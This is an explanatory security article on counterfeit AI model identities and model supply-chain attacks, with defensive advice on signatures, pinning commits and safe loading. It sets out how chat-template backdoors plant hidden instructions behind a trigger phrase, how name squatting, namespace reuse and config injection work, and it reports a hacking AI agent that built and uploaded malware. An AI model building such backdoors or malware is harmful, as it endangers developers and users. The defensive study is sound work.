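# Counterfeit AI model identities: fake model cards, unsigned triggers, and how to check which model you have

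## What identifies a model, and what can be faked

The full identity of an AI model consists of its publisher, its exact files, the earlier model it was built from and, if a company runs it as an online service, the system that actually produces the answers. A counterfeit identity is a false claim about any of these, made so that others will rely on it. Making one can take very little skill, because people mostly recognise a model by its name and description, which anyone can copy.

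Programs now choose models too. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as downloading a file or calling a service. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public website for sharing models, began tracking agents' use of its site in April 2026. According to its *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work with the Hub*, it has since counted 39,500 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 48.6 million requests, and 34,800 users of OpenAI's Codex, with 36.4 million. Hugging Face lists searching for models among the uses behind these requests, along with other work such as building datasets and training models.

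Suppose a developer tells such an agent to "use the latest version of model X". The agent has to work out where X is, which version is newest, and whether that version suits the task. For each of these, its only evidence may be text written by a stranger.

### The parts of a published model

A published model is usually a set of files. The largest part is the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model turns input into output. A configuration records the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, so that software can load the weights correctly. The chat template turns a conversation into a single text in the format the model expects, and the tokenizer splits that text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes as numbers.

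Templates differ even between models trained from the same base model. Developers create a base model by training it on a huge body of text, and often then train it further on conversations, which is called fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They use different markers for the start of a user's message, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

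A chat template is also a program. Most developers write theirs in Jinja, a templating language that allows Python-like code (Hugging Face, *Writing a chat template*). Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the template runs on every call to the model, before the model receives the user's words. Whoever edits the template can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

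A model card is a document, published with a model, in which the publisher describes the model's maker, base model, uses, limits and test results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They worried that developers released models with very little documentation, so that people discovered serious errors, such as the failures of commercial face recognition on darker-skinned women, only after being harmed by them or encountering them in use. They wanted publishers to disclose how a model performs for different groups of people and which uses it is unsuitable for. Their list of sections includes the developer, date and version, but has no place for a digest or a signature, the two tools that could tie a card to particular files. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and they thought it unlikely, at least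 in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading accounts of a model's results.

So the card was a tool for disclosure, and Mitchell and colleagues did not design it to prove a model's identity. On Hugging Face, a card is a text file named README.md with a block of structured entries at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, publishers don't have to include a card, and those who do should fill it in to the best of their knowledge.

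A model hub is a website that stores and distributes models. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, names ONNX Model Zoo, Kaggle and ModelScope as well as Hugging Face. Hugging Face says it hosts over two million models, each in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files.

Many of these repositories hold copies prepared by someone other than the original maker. Makers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce the smaller, compressed ("quantized") versions that people run on their own machines. Fogel and colleagues report that in April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories containing more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into a single file. Unfamiliar publishers are therefore normal on a hub, which makes an impostor harder to spot.

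### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short value that software computes from a file by a fixed public procedure. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3. Changing one byte of a file changes its digest, even if the file is many gigabytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. Someone who has the right digest for model X can download X from anywhere and check it.

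The hard part is getting the right digest to compare against. A forger can upload altered files and list the digest of those files on the model card, and the downloader's check will then succeed.

A signature addresses this by tying the digest to the holder of a private key. Alice, a publisher, keeps her private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Her software computes the digest of her file "hello" and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a forger changes the file to "Hello", the digest changes and Alice's signature is no longer valid for it. He cannot make a new signature that matches her public key without her private key, but he can make his own keys, sign with them, and call himself Alice. A valid signature is evidence about Alice only if the person checking it knows from another source which public key is hers.

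*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project on securing AI systems, puts the steps in the same order. A model's user first decides whether to trust the signer's identity and then checks the signature. The guide divides signed claims into three forms. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A signer can still lie, but the signature lets others attribute the lie to the signer and stop trusting that signer's later claims.

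### Four claims about identity

The first claim is about the publisher. A forger can open an account with a name close to a famous one and fill the page with a copied card. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of companies about software supply chains, records one participant's view that verifying whether a downloaded model really comes from its claimed authors is an open problem, though signing tools have developed since. A signature from a key that demonstrably belongs to the publisher could settle the matter, as could a link to the repository from a website that the publisher controls. When our agent searches a hub for "model X" and takes the most plausible result, it has only a repository name and a card.

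The second claim is about the exact files. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list replacing a model with something malicious among the risks of open models, and say attackers have already exploited some of the risks they discuss. A matching digest from a trustworthy source is strong evidence for this claim if it covers the whole release. Publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates and metadata that such a signature leaves out, and notes that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. The usual way to cover a whole release is a signed manifest, which lists a digest for each file.

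If the maker of X released only full-precision weights, there may be no official digest for a volunteer's compressed GGUF copy. The downloader can confirm that the file is the one the volunteer uploaded, but has to trust the volunteer that it really is a copy of X.

The word "latest" adds a difficulty of its own. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a useful definition. They write r(i; c) for the system that a name i leads to in a context c, where the context may be a time, a user or a region. A name is stable over a set of contexts C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. On a hub that keeps its files in Git, a widely used system for recording versions, a person can ask for a model in three ways, as Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* sets out:

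| What the request names | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|
| A branch, such as "main" | No. Branches follow the newest change. |
| A tag, such as "v2.0" | By convention only. The owner can move or delete it. |
| A commit hash, a digest-like identifier of one recorded state | Yes, by construction. |

Like a branch name, "latest" can refer to different versions over time. A developer who gives an instruction about the latest version can't specify its digest in advance, because the file may not exist yet. The developer can decide in advance whom to trust to identify the latest version, but this requires an authenticated statement from the publisher.

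In practice the agent may find something much weaker, such as the "new_version" entry described in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. A card's author types the name of a newer model there, and the site shows a link to that model. If the newer card also has a "new_version" entry, the link goes straight to the last model in the chain. An agent that follows the link lets each card's author in the chain choose which model it uses next. An intruder who takes over one of those authors' accounts can redirect everyone who follows the link from an earlier card by editing a line of text.

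The third claim concerns lineage, the chain of base models from which a model was made. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 survey of how flawed models spread, cites earlier findings that these dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked, and lists provenance among the unresolved issues researchers have identified. On Hugging Face, whoever writes a model card can fill in a "base_model" entry, which the site displays on the model's page and uses to list the known derivatives of each base model. Hugging Face doesn't describe any check of this entry against the weights. A false entry could therefore get an unrelated model listed as a derivative of a respected one. Our agent, checking that the new version of X still comes from the base model its developer approved, would read the false entry and continue.

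A signed provenance claim would at least show who vouches for a model's lineage. Comparing the model's weights with those of its claimed original can give evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's word, because fine-tuning often leaves measurable traces of the original, which researchers call a fingerprint.

The fourth claim applies when X is a hosted service. The agent receives no files. It sends a request containing a model's name and gets text back, and the operator decides what runs under that name. A reseller can substitute a cheaper model. Even an honest provider affects the output, because a hosted system includes instructions, filters, hardware and serving software as well as weights.

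Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to OpenAI under six model names, with the same prompt and settings each time. They recorded the "system_fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration behind it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under its name. The codes varied even for names with a fixed date, which users tend to treat as frozen versions. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and a change of hardware might alter it, so the variation is not evidence that the company swapped its models. But a user cannot tell from the name or the code whether the system is the same as last month.

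There are two better ways to check which model a hosted service is running. The first is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software, and possibly which model, it has loaded. This requires the provider's cooperation. The second is to send the service test questions and compare its answers with the genuine model's. Anyone can do this, but it gives only a probability, and it can fail if the provider recognises the questions.

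### Two meanings of "trigger"

Many systems fetch each new version of a model under a standing instruction, rather than waiting for a person to ask each time. The event or record that starts the fetch is called an update trigger. It may be a release notice, a branch that now points to a different commit, or a webhook, which is an automatic message from one server to another. If the trigger is unsigned and nothing else authenticates it, the receiver cannot tell who issued it, so anyone able to send the message or edit the record can start a change of model.

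A signature on the files shows who vouched for them but not whether they are the newest version. An attacker could pass off an old, validly signed version with a known flaw as the latest release.

A backdoor trigger is something else entirely: an input pattern that switches on hidden behaviour in a model. An attacker can plant the behaviour in the weights through training, or in the chat template. The template version is easy to write down. Let T(m) be the text that the honest template makes from a conversation m. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, the altered template T′ works as follows:

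- if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, T′(m) is T(m) with the attacker's hidden instructions placed in front of it;
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Unless a test includes the trigger phrase, the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the unaltered one. The alteration took fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds.

"Unsigned" here describes the files that contain the backdoor, not the trigger phrase. Without a signature, the recipient cannot tell whether the files come from the maker of X or from someone who altered them on the way. A template attack of this kind needs only the ability to publish a modified copy. If the maker signs the complete release and the agent checks it against the right key, the attack is blocked. A backdoor that the maker planted, or that entered the weights through poisoned training data before the maker signed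 them, would still pass the check.

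## Judging a model card and its publisher

A model's page on a hub shows an account name, a card, a list of files and some popularity counts. A forger can copy or inflate much of this, but the result often doesn't fit together, or doesn't fit the real publisher's page. A reader can look for the mismatch without special tools, in four steps:

1. Find the publisher's account by starting from the publisher's own website.
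2. Compare the card with the original.
3. Read the file list against what the card promises.
4. Give downloads and likes almost no weight.

Only a link from the publisher's website can establish who published the repository. The other checks catch careless fakes, but a careful forger could pass them.

### Finding the publisher's account

A Hugging Face repository's address consists of an account name and a model name. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, at openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May, a counterfeit had appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Anyone can reuse a model's name under another account, so the account name is the part to check.

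Attackers choose account names that sound like the real publisher's. *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face*, an earlier report by Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code, describes repositories under the name "facebook-llama" that ran unwanted code when users loaded them. Meta, formerly Facebook, makes the Llama models but publishes them as "meta-llama". Protect AI calls this practice name squatting.

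In 2025 researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and flagged 1,574 as potentially malicious squatting. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. The researchers also examined 127,011 organisation accounts and found squatting patterns in 302, of which about 15 (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent. Most of the lookalikes therefore gave no clear sign of harm, as one might expect, since volunteers on the site publish adapted copies under names that include the original's. A similar name alone doesn't establish that a model is fraudulent or where it came from.

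The publisher's website is a better starting point if the reader gets its address from a reliable source, such as a contract or documentation already in use, rather than from a search engine. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes fake projects that the security company Check Point found on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The projects posed as apps called GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus. They appeared among Google's top results, most likely because the attackers had tuned their titles and descriptions for search engines. Each download included a genuine program with a valid signature from OpenAI or Anthropic. When the victim ran that program, it loaded the attackers' file, which the signature did not cover.

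A link from OpenAI's website to a repository is evidence that the repository is OpenAI's, because adding that link requires control of the website. A link from a model card to OpenAI is weak evidence, since anyone can add one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) notes that the counterfeit Privacy Filter card linked to OpenAI's real model card, a PDF.

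Many honest repositories will fail this step. A volunteer who compresses model X can't expect the maker of X to link to the result, so the reader has to decide whether to trust a stranger or look for an official copy.

### A copied card with one changed instruction

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the fake Privacy Filter on 7 May 2026, when it was among the most prominent repositories on Hugging Face. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The one difference HiddenLayer found was that the fake card told users to download the whole repository and run "start.bat" on Windows or "loader.py" on Linux and macOS.

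The second file began by printing fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary loading script. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum, or digest, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and tried to run it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could replace it at any time without anyone watching the repository seeing a change.

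HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran these files on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised. It recommends disconnecting the machine, wiping it instead of trying to clean it, and replacing every password and key stored on it. It also advises against logging in to anything from that machine before taking these steps.

A person who reads the two cards one after the other might well miss the difference, because nearly everything matches and the added instruction looks like normal setup advice. A line-by-line text comparison would show it immediately. The lines to examine first are instructions to run a script, install something or switch off a protection. These matter even more when the reader is an agent with permission to run commands, since it may treat them as part of its user's task.

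Overlap between two model cards proves little by itself. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, point out that the cards of fine-tuned, merged and compressed models often extend the base model's card. Their example is a compressed copy of Llama 2 whose card combines Meta's text with a volunteer's own. The card of an honest copy normally identifies it as a copy and names the original. The Open-OSS card instead repeated OpenAI's description as if it were the repository's own.

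Good writing is also weak evidence that a model card is genuine. Toma and colleagues used a language model to write new cards for 48 models from their files, associated papers and other material. Every statement was correct in 26 of the cards, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. A forger could use the same method to produce a competent card for a model that has none to copy. Honest publishers can use such tools too, so an error on a card is not a sign of forgery.

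A short card is weak evidence that a model is counterfeit, because many popular models have short cards. Toma and colleagues found cards for 993 of 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description.

### What the hub records and what the author declares

A model's page mixes information that the hub generates with statements that the card's author wrote, and the two can look equally official. Hugging Face leaves a card's accuracy to its author, so a cautious reader treats every entry on it as the author's claim unless the page names someone else who checked it.

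| What the page shows | Where it comes from | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The account's owner chooses it. Publishing under it requires access to the account. | Good evidence of the publisher, once the publisher's website confirms the account |
| File names and sizes | The hub lists the files it stores. | Reliable about which files exist, not about what they do |
| Downloads and likes | The hub counts them. | Weak, because outsiders can inflate them |
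| Maker, uses and limits | The card's author types them. | A declaration |
| Base model | The card's author types it in the block of structured entries. | A declaration, and often absent |
| Test results | The card's author usually supplies them. | A declaration until someone else repeats the test |
| Newer version | The card's author types it. | A declaration that can send readers to any model |

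The base-model entry deserves particular care because Hugging Face uses it to build its lists of derivatives. Toma and colleagues also relied on the lineage declared on cards to exclude derivative models from their sample, and found that some cards don't clearly specify a base model. A blank entry therefore doesn't mean that the publisher trained the model from scratch. Testing a declared base model requires comparing the weights.

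Some publishers put a model's claimed lineage in its name. HiddenLayer found six related repositories with a similar malicious loader, one of which was named "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF". The name describes a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and packed in the GGUF format. The publisher chose the name as freely as the rest of the card, so its detail is not evidence that the description is true.

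### Reading the file list

The parameter count on a model card implies an approximate size for the weight files. A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes up about N × b / 8 bytes, so seven billion parameters at 16 bits each need about 14 gigabytes. Compressed to four bits each, they need about 3.5 gigabytes, and in practice slightly more, because compressed formats also store numbers for converting the values back.

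This calculation would have exposed a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its configuration described a Qwen2 language model with 24 layers, but its only supposed weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. A file that size can hold about 5,000 parameters at 16 bits each, while the smallest Qwen2 model has roughly half a billion. Loading the file gave an attacker remote control of the machine. It stayed on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. When it was discovered, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet run.

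A much larger campaign used the same disguise. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026, and the attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 to reach people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

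The most popular of them, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. It held a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The script ran if the user had allowed the repository to supply its own Python code, which some models legitimately need to do. The word "tiny" probably made the small download seem less suspicious to users expecting a small test model, but even a tiny model needs a weights file.

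According to Antipov, the scanners on Hugging Face missed the threat because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. A clean scan is therefore no substitute for checking the file list. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts linked to the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

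Making such fakes no longer requires much human work. On 24 November 2026 a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", supposedly a version of one of Meta's models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes what JFrog, a software-security company, found when it investigated. The repository contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Two files in a format that developers often use for weights held the same malicious code.

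Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine used to build it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded from this leak, with high confidence, that ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the fake. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance", which borrowed the name of a model family from the French company Mistral. Blocking the account's old name would not have protected a user from this second fake. By the calculation above, a model with seven billion parameters should come with gigabytes of weights, but this one had none, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

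A file of the right size, however, doesn't prove that the model is genuine or safe. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that hid malware at the end of GGUF files, after the model's own data. The attacker later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command for unpacking the malware. The files had to contain a working model for this to happen, so their sizes would have looked plausible.

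Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. That is about one repository in 650,000, but a user's risk may be much higher. A scan of public repositories can't include fakes that Hugging Face has already removed, such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Users also don't pick repositories at random, and attackers work to make theirs easy to find.

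### Discounting popularity

Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts almost certainly inflated.

HiddenLayer's published evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and the other ten fitted neither pattern. Some of these accounts also followed the account behind the six related repositories. HiddenLayer did not publish a similar breakdown of the downloads, so how many came from real people is unknown.

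Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads it reports is not the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received only about $5,000. The 28,412 downloads of qwen2-tiny don't show how many victims it had, or how many users were satisfied with it.

Attackers can also fake popularity on a large scale. In late November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that spread malware through fake pages for video-game cheats, as reported in TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The accounts gave each other's GitHub projects about 340,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), around 200 per project. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some with spoofed pages and others empty.

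An account's age doesn't help much in judging a model card. The campaign created 3,501 pages in a single day on 175 Hugging Face accounts, most of which dated from the previous year.

Download counts and trending ranks are most misleading just after a release, when many people are looking for the new model and the official repository may have had little time to gather downloads. An agent that sorts search results by either measure could then choose the counterfeit over the original. It would do better to ignore both when checking identity and confirm the publisher's account instead.

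### When the publisher is genuine but the results are not

A confirmed publisher can still make false claims about what a model can do, as in the well-known case of Reflection 70B. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small company HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open-source model. He described it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and published test scores that put it level with or ahead of the leading commercial models of the time.

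Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran the published weights and could not reproduce the scores. In its tests, the model did worse than the Llama 3.1 70B it was supposed to improve on. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave testers access to a version on a private service. Artificial Analysis got better results there, though still below the original claims, and could not confirm that the service was running the public weights. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data for the model, later acknowledged that the original scores had not been reproducible.

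Checking the account name and file sizes would not have exposed this, since the account was Shumer's own and the repository held a real model of about the right size. Someone had to download the files and repeat the tests. A reader who can't do that should look for results from an independent tester who used the downloadable files, not a service run by the publisher. Testing the claimed base model in the same way also helps. If the new model does no better than the base model, the card's claim of an improvement is in doubt.

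## Fetching the exact files and loading them safely

Most developers load a model by passing its repository's name to a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which downloads the files and loads the model in one step. Even when the repository is the right one, the same name can lead to different files a month later, and some models come with code that runs when the model loads.

Developers can rule out silent changes almost completely by requesting an exact version and keeping their own copy. They can be less certain of preventing the publisher's code from running. For six months, a flaw in Transformers let a stranger's model run code on machines whose owners hadn't permitted it.

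### How a name becomes files

Suppose Alice publishes a model as alice/translator, and a developer's program asks Transformers to load it by that name. The library goes through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for a folder called alice/translator on the developer's machine and, if there is one, loads the model from it.
2. Otherwise it asks Hugging Face for the repository. If Alice has moved the repository to another account, Hugging Face redirects the request.
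3. Unless the program asked for a particular version, the library takes the newest commit on the "main" branch.
4. It stores the files in a cache on the machine. If Alice has updated them by the next load, it downloads the newer ones.

Most changes are innocent. For example, if Alice fixes a mistake in her chat template, everyone who loads alice/translator gets the fix without changing their code. But an intruder with Alice's password could replace the weights, and users would get those automatically too.

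### Pinning a version

The remedy is to request the model by its commit hash, which developers call pinning, because branches and tags can move. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that a program can also download from a pull request, a proposed change that may come from a stranger. The developer should therefore take the commit from the main branch's history and choose the version whose file list and card they have examined. The request must give the full hash, not the seven-character short form.

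Two commands download that version into a folder and check it:

```
hf download alice/translator --revision FULL_COMMIT --local-dir ./translator
hf cache verify alice/translator --revision FULL_COMMIT --local-dir ./translator
```

The second command compares the files with the digests Hugging Face holds for the commit, and it has options to fail if any files are missing or extra. The comparison catches a damaged download or a file altered after the download. But Hugging Face supplies both the files and the digests, so the check doesn't help if Hugging Face's records are wrong.

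The developer should also compute a SHA-256 digest of every file and store the list where nobody who can change the files can reach it. Hugging Face uses SHA-256 only for large files, such as weights. It identifies smaller files, which usually include the configuration and the chat template, by SHA-1, an older procedure. Since 2017, researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

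The next step is to copy the model to storage that the developer's organisation controls. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, recommend this for sensitive or production systems, after a thorough scan. The copy stays available if Alice deletes her repository, and nothing she uploads later can affect it.

Before every load, the program computes the digests again and stops if any differs from the list. Otherwise, it loads the model from the folder, setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 or passing local_files_only=True so that Transformers doesn't download missing files from the hub.

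Few public projects even pin their downloads to a specific commit. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 leading open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and two as safe, counting branches and tags as unpinned. They examined only public code, so their figures would not include a company that loads everything from an internal copy. They also wrote *B615*, a check for the free Python code scanner Bandit. It flags downloads that don't specify a commit, which makes them easy to find in an existing project.

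### When someone else takes over the name

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. They call this attack model namespace reuse, and illustrate it with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

If DentalAI deletes its account, requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry fail with a 404 "not found" error. An attacker can then register the name DentalAI and upload a harmful model called toothfAIry. Every program that still uses the old name will stop failing and load the attacker's model.

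A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name (code 307), so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the redirect stops and the programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

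Pinning a commit protects against both. The attacker's repository won't contain the pinned commit unless the attacker copies DentalAI's original history, and in that case the commit still points to the original files.

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models still listed as verified for deployment although their authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the environment running it, a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

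The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They later removed the harmful code from both models. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that also offers models from Hugging Face, listed several models vulnerable to the same attack.

In these cases, the customer may never have visited Hugging Face. A customer who picks a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue will reasonably assume that the company knows where it comes from, but Google's check mark meant only that the model could be deployed.

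Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for repositories that load models from accounts whose names were free to register. They report thousands, including well-known ones, but give no exact number. Some used the name only as a default value or in an example, so not all of their users would have loaded the model.

Google received the report in February 2025 and now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared, marking them as unverified so that customers can't deploy them. A scan that only checks whether the author's account exists could still miss a name that an attacker registers between two scans. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change by either. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed, and it is safest to assume that it does. Inactivity alone doesn't seem to free a name. According to a reply in the Hugging Face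 forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, the company neither removes inactive accounts nor hands over their names.

A developer can check old code by requesting each model it uses. If a request returns a "not found" error or redirects to another account, the developer should check whether the original account still exists, and stop using the old name if it doesn't. A redirect is some evidence that the old owner agreed to the move, because Hugging Face lets someone transfer a repository between organisations only if they have admin rights in the old one and at least write access to the new one (*Repository Settings*).

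### When a local path leads to a public repository

Transformers accepts a local folder or a Hugging Face repository through the same argument, and a short folder path looks exactly like a repository name. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how an attacker can exploit this. Developers often save their fine-tuned models in a folder called "checkpoints" and write code that loads "checkpoints/my-model". If they share the code without the folder, Transformers doesn't find the model on the next person's machine and looks for it on Hugging Face, under an account called "checkpoints".

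Checkmarx, a software-security company, found this mistake in an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company. The account name was available, so an attacker could have registered it and supplied the model to everyone who ran the sample. The sample also allowed the repository to run its own code, so the attacker could have taken control of those users' machines.

Small differences in the path decide what happens:

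| Path in the code | Result if the folder is missing |
|---|---|
| checkpoints/my-model | Transformers looks for the model on Hugging Face |
| ./checkpoints/my-model | Loading fails |
| /data/checkpoints/my-model | Loading fails |
| project/checkpoints/my-model | Loading fails, because a repository name has only two parts |

A folder name containing a character that Hugging Face forbids in account names, such as an underscore, is also safe for now, but Checkmarx advises against relying on this because the rules could change. Checkmarx instead recommends an absolute path, a path that begins with "./", or the two settings that turn off downloads.

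Checkmarx reported the problem to Hugging Face in October 2025 and registered "checkpoints" and several similar names itself to keep them from attackers. Other names, including "output", "tmp" and "pretrained", already had owners. "Pretrained" appears in the code of Amphion, an open-source project. Checkmarx found no malicious activity in these accounts but couldn't tell why their owners had chosen the names. Hugging Face's security team suggests that large organisations use its paid service to restrict downloads to a list of approved models, which would also block unexpected repositories.

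### Why loading a model can run code

Weights are numbers, but a file that stores them in Python's pickle format, an older option, can also contain instructions that run when a program opens it. The newer safetensors format avoids this. Passing `use_safetensors=True` makes Transformers stop with an error if a repository has no weights in that format.

Transformers has built-in code for many common model designs, but a researcher who invents a new one also has to supply Python files that define how the library uses the weights. The trust_remote_code setting is off by default, and changing it to True allows Transformers to download and run these files. They run with the same rights as the user's other programs, so they can read passwords, delete documents or contact a server.

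How many models rely on such code? Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted repositories with custom loading code on five hubs:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
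| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

They identified most of these by a label or by typical file names, so the figures are estimates of how many models need the code. They included every OpenMMLab repository from the start because that hub has its own loading library. Even so, a developer who refuses all custom code can still use the great majority of models on Hugging Face. Refusing it is more limiting for developers who want unusual or very new designs. Of the custom-code models on Hugging Face, 64.4% generate text.

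There is little evidence on how much of this code is malicious. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than three-quarters of its findings were assert statements, which are common and mostly harmless. A search for known malware patterns matched 7%, mainly because of file-format markers. Four other scanners, including some that Hugging Face uses, found nothing in the code that runs during loading. Siddiq and colleagues note that those tools mainly inspect the weight files, so a clean result doesn't show that the code is safe.

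Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented automatic malware scanning as of October 2025, and none fully isolated custom code while it ran. OpenMMLab relied on its maintainers to review contributions. Users therefore have to decide whether to trust the code, and many misunderstand what they are deciding. In developers' discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others believed that pinning a version switched the setting on, or the reverse. Pinning and trust_remote_code are independent. Someone who has to allow custom code should read it and pin the commit they read.

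### The flaw that bypassed the setting

Many organisations forbid trust_remote_code=True and consider loading a model safe without it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that could let an attacker bypass that rule with one line in a model's configuration.

The Transformers library can speed up attention, the calculation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. It uses kernels, small optimised programs that it can download from separate Hugging Face repositories. The library stored the choice of kernel in an internal entry called `_attn_implementation_internal`. When it read a model's configuration file, it copied every entry into its own settings, including this one, which model publishers were never supposed to control.

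An attacker could exploit the flaw by publishing a malicious kernel and then an ordinary-looking model whose configuration named the kernel's repository in that entry. When a victim loaded the model, Transformers downloaded and ran the kernel without checking trust_remote_code or showing a warning. The model could work normally afterwards.

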